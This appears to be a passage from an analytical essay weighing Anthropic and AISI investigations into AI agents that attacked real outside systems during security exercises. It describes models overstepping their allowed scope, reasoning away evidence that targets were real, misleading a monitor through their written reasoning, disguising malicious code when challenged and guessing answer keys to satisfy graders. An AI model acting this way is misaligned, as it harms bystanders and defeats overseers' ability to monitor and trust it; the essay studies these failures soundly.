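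This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but not that its reading during the incident was entirely unreasonable. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies lacked that information. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 1,000 to 1 that any internet the model reached was fake, and each result was twice as likely on a real system as on a simulated one. A single result would then barely change the odds, but ten independent results would bring them to about even. The results were not fully independent, since a thorough simulation would fake them all. Still, the model took nearly 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

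The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. By the time it published, the rate was close to zero. The rate then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can continue. New evidence doesn't explain that jump well, so the accumulated transcript had probably been influencing the answers.

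The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers described as private notes. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in 7% of cases. In 56%, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

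### Changing the evidence

The investigators also resampled the run after adding clearer signs that the internet was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns with these signs, up from about 11% without them. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Signs that the internet was fake also made no clear difference to how often it went ahead.

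This is the strongest evidence against the July account, but the model could write that a target might be real and still think it very unlikely. When the investigators asked the resampled model directly about real-world impact, only 17% of its answers acknowledged any, compared with 10% without the added signs, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The added signs may have changed the model's wording more than its estimate. Still, even a modest chance of attacking strangers should have made it stop and check, so the charge of recklessness does not depend on settling what it believed.

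A more explicit message had a much larger effect. When the investigators added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never stuck to its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. A system indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to change its behavior. Mythos 5 seems to have treated anything less than an outright statement that the host was real as permission to continue.

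The model was also more likely to stop when a warning was recent. It stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning. If so, part of the explanation is a tendency to continue what it was already doing, which doesn't require the model to be pursuing a target.

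Readings of the model's internal activity added little, and Anthropic treated them as weak support for its other findings. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders gave some indication that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly called it simulated. Another tool showed slightly more activity associated with words such as "perhaps" when the model wrote that the environment was simulated. The autoencoder descriptions also mentioned rationalisation in 4% of the follow-up answers that called the model's actions harmless, but a description of the model as building a justification could be a fair summary of any answer that argues for continuing.

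Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors as well as the company's first investigators. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because references to a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted.

### Three models with different failures

The same tests gave different results for the other two models that Anthropic examined in depth.

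| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about its target | Part of a simulation | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| Effect of clearer signs of reality | More hedging, but no clear change in its actions | Occasionally made it back off | None |
| What reliably stopped it | A direct statement that the host was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | A user's note that access was prohibited |
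| What it did when questioned | Contradicted itself and admitted less | Conceded that its reasoning was biased | Conceded that it had no permission |

After its target disappeared, the research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. During that period it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy labelled 66% as real. When the investigators replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

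The model's decision to stop attacking the real company is less reassuring than it looked in the original transcript. In reruns from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the same reasoning carried over from one block to the next, it might never stop. The investigators do not know which is closer to the truth. Replacing the real company's name with a fictional one lowered the rate to zero, so recognising the company made some difference.

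When asked, Opus 4.7 described the company as real in 89% of answers, but it also described itself as authorised in 75%. Its rate of acting against the site stayed at about two-thirds when a business registration record was added to make the company look more obviously real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. A note from the user prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

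These results suggest that Opus 4.7's attack depended on a false belief about permission. That is close to a misreading, except that the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns. Whenever the investigators asked who had granted it authorisation, it conceded that it had none. But they also asked what it should do if it could not name a specific grant, which strongly suggested the answer. The concession is therefore weaker evidence than the change in behaviour after the banner and the note.

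Anthropic has not studied the early version of Opus 4.6 in the same depth. It considers that model's incident the least worrying, partly because the model tried to give up eight times. The model assumed that the systems it found belonged to the exercise, though it never called its environment a simulation.

### AISI replays the attack on the maintainer

In October, AISI published its own analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from a summary of the transcript just before the model submitted its malicious code. The original summary had described real people as "personas", which would have passed the mistaken idea on to the model each time it resumed. The researchers replaced such wording with neutral descriptions, then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person outside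 the scope of the exercise.

They used each edited summary in two ways. In some runs, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

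This is a more direct demonstration of the gap than Anthropic's, because the model could state the relevant facts correctly and attacked anyway. However, the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps. A model that treats its notes as a plan might follow them without weighing the warnings elsewhere, which would fit Anthropic's momentum effect. The summary is also an unusual place for instructions about scope, which normally come from the user or the developer.

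Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The result depended partly on the question, since when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

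### Reasons that supported only one conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and judged 15 kinds clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI or a planted character, but many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date, although it was itself released that year. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider because a real exercise would never authorise an attack on one. That argument assumes that the attack was authorised, which was the point in dispute.

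Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, which is essentially what Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

That one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so the researchers were less likely to judge an argument for that conclusion invalid. A fairer test would include cases where the person is simulated but the clues are mixed. If the model leaned towards "simulated" only when that conclusion let it continue, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger. If it leaned that way regardless, the cause could be a general expectation of being in a simulation.

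That alternative deserves serious consideration because many training tasks are simulations. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was only a mock-up, and it was right about the website. A model with that history might assume that a real website is also a mock-up, because that assumption was justified in training.

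But a fixed expectation would not explain why the answers changed as the attack went on. Even with all 16 clarifications in its summary, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it solve the exercise. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed during those 25 runs and judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, supported a link in one, and did neither in six. Mythos 5's stated view was therefore moving against the evidence, as the motivated-reasoning account predicts.

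### Better training or better recognition of tests

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour and that later Claude models do better. Both organisations tested the models in new, fully simulated exercises. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

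| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because its definition is broader and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since about three-quarters of that model's runs ended early when the transcript ran out of space.

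Low rates can also have different causes. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in AISI's scenarios, but it mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model deterred only by obstacles might attack once it became more capable, and the rates for OpenAI's models did rise with capability, to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) had already reported this increase. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret.

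The two organisations disagree about why the newer Claude models improved, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also reports. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training contributed. AISI does not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that their alignment was being tested. The possibility of such a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, and much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models.

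Anthropic has some experimental evidence for its view. Before release, it trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early forms of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Such a task might present a legitimate obstacle and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because its employees found it much more usable, and now considers that a mistake. It later took a checkpoint from midway through the reinforcement learning and trained it with a broader set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2 before this training and 2.8 after it. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

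Because the two branches started from the same checkpoint, this is good evidence that the training changed the model's behaviour in such scenarios. It does not fully answer AISI's objection, because practice on tasks designed to test a model's limits could also teach it to recognise similar tests, and the biased-reasoning scores came from simulated scenarios.

Replays of the real incidents partly avoid this problem, because the earlier results in those transcripts came from real systems. When rerun from the point where it had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time. From the same point, Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time and Opus 5 declined every time. This suggests that the improvement isn't only due to spotting unrealistic simulations. But the newer models were continuing another model's transcript for a single turn and could still have suspected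 a test. Opus 5 also almost never declined in the research model's transcript.

A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely, while one that suspects a test of its alignment may hold back. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Researchers could strengthen or weaken each suspicion separately and compare the reruns to see how much of the improvement remains when neither is present.

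The two organisations' accounts of the original problem also differ on the role of training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them continue a task. Anthropic looked for this and found milder biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, but the rate did not rise during training. This is evidence against a strong, steady reward for such reasoning, although a behaviour can persist at a constant rate because training never penalises it. AISI lacks the records needed to settle this. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

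### Where the deviations pointed

In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Mythos 5 briefly looked for money, but only to pay for something its plan required. It tried many methods over many hours and kept returning to the flag. Neither noise nor a single narrow habit would produce that pattern.

AISI's incident included behaviour that Anthropic had not seen in its own four incidents. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents reused what it had left. AISI attributes these acts to persistence with the assigned challenge, although they resemble the work of a system with its own plans more than the behaviour in Anthropic's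 incidents did. The agent was hiding its intentions from the people whose approval it needed, which is different from hiding them from its evaluators.

The attempts to quit are better evidence against an alternative objective. The early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to stop. When the investigators gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task, it used the command in every rerun that began when its target went down. A system pursuing access to outside computers for its own purposes would have had little reason to quit. But seven runs cannot rule out a goal that did not appear in them, and Mythos 5 never had an equivalent test.

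This still leaves two explanations, overpursuit of the task and reward-seeking. The user asked for the flag, and finding the flag was also what counted as success. In AISI's exercise, a submission tool even confirmed whether an answer was correct. The deviations therefore fit both explanations, just as moving toward the coin in CoinRun's training levels also meant moving toward the right-hand wall.

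Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive was probably to complete assigned tasks, but say this is difficult to analyse. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training is the main reason some models were more willing to leave their test environments. It trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flawed tasks. In 38% of runs, the variant carried out a simulated attack modelled on an incident at OpenAI. None of the production models, including Mythos 5, did so. This shows that training in reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but does not establish that it caused the real ones. Such training could teach a model to care about its score, or just to finish tasks by any means.

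Other training records do suggest that some deviations were aimed at satisfying a grader. Of the episodes flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, 42.1% involved the model arguing that the tests would not check for a violation. In another 15.5%, the model guessed at the answer key. In one example, it worked out that the answer was 7 but gave 6 because it expected the key to list 6. A model pursuing the user's task would have had no reason to do that. The published excerpts from the incidents themselves mostly concern whether the target was real and in scope, but as with o3, this does not rule out reward-seeking.

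The research model's willingness to quit does not distinguish between the explanations either, because the model was told in its instructions that quitting would not be penalised. A reward-seeker would lose nothing by quitting, and an agent that took the user's wishes too far would now have the user's permission to stop. The test would be more informative if quitting lowered the model's score. If the model still quit, reward-seeking would be a poor explanation.

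The pattern seems similar outside security exercises. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. This suggests that the problem also occurs when prompts don't ask for an attack, but a workaround that completes the task is also consistent with both explanations.

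An experiment would have to separate what the user needs from what the grader rewards. Researchers could rerun the exercise in a sealed simulation, starting before the model commits to a plan. In one version, the user still needs the flag, but the grader gives marks only for an accurate report of what the model tried. In the other, the flag earns full marks, but the user no longer needs it and asks only for the report. Out-of-scope attacks should be more common in the first version if overpursuit is the cause, and in the second if reward-seeking is. Similar rates would suggest another cause, perhaps momentum.

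Stating the new rules in the prompt might not work on Mythos 5, which explained away so much evidence about the internet. Researchers could instead train the beliefs into the model, as in the experiments that measured the grader gap, and ask it direct questions to check that it had absorbed them. They would also have to watch what it did, since Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the maintainer and then continue the attack.
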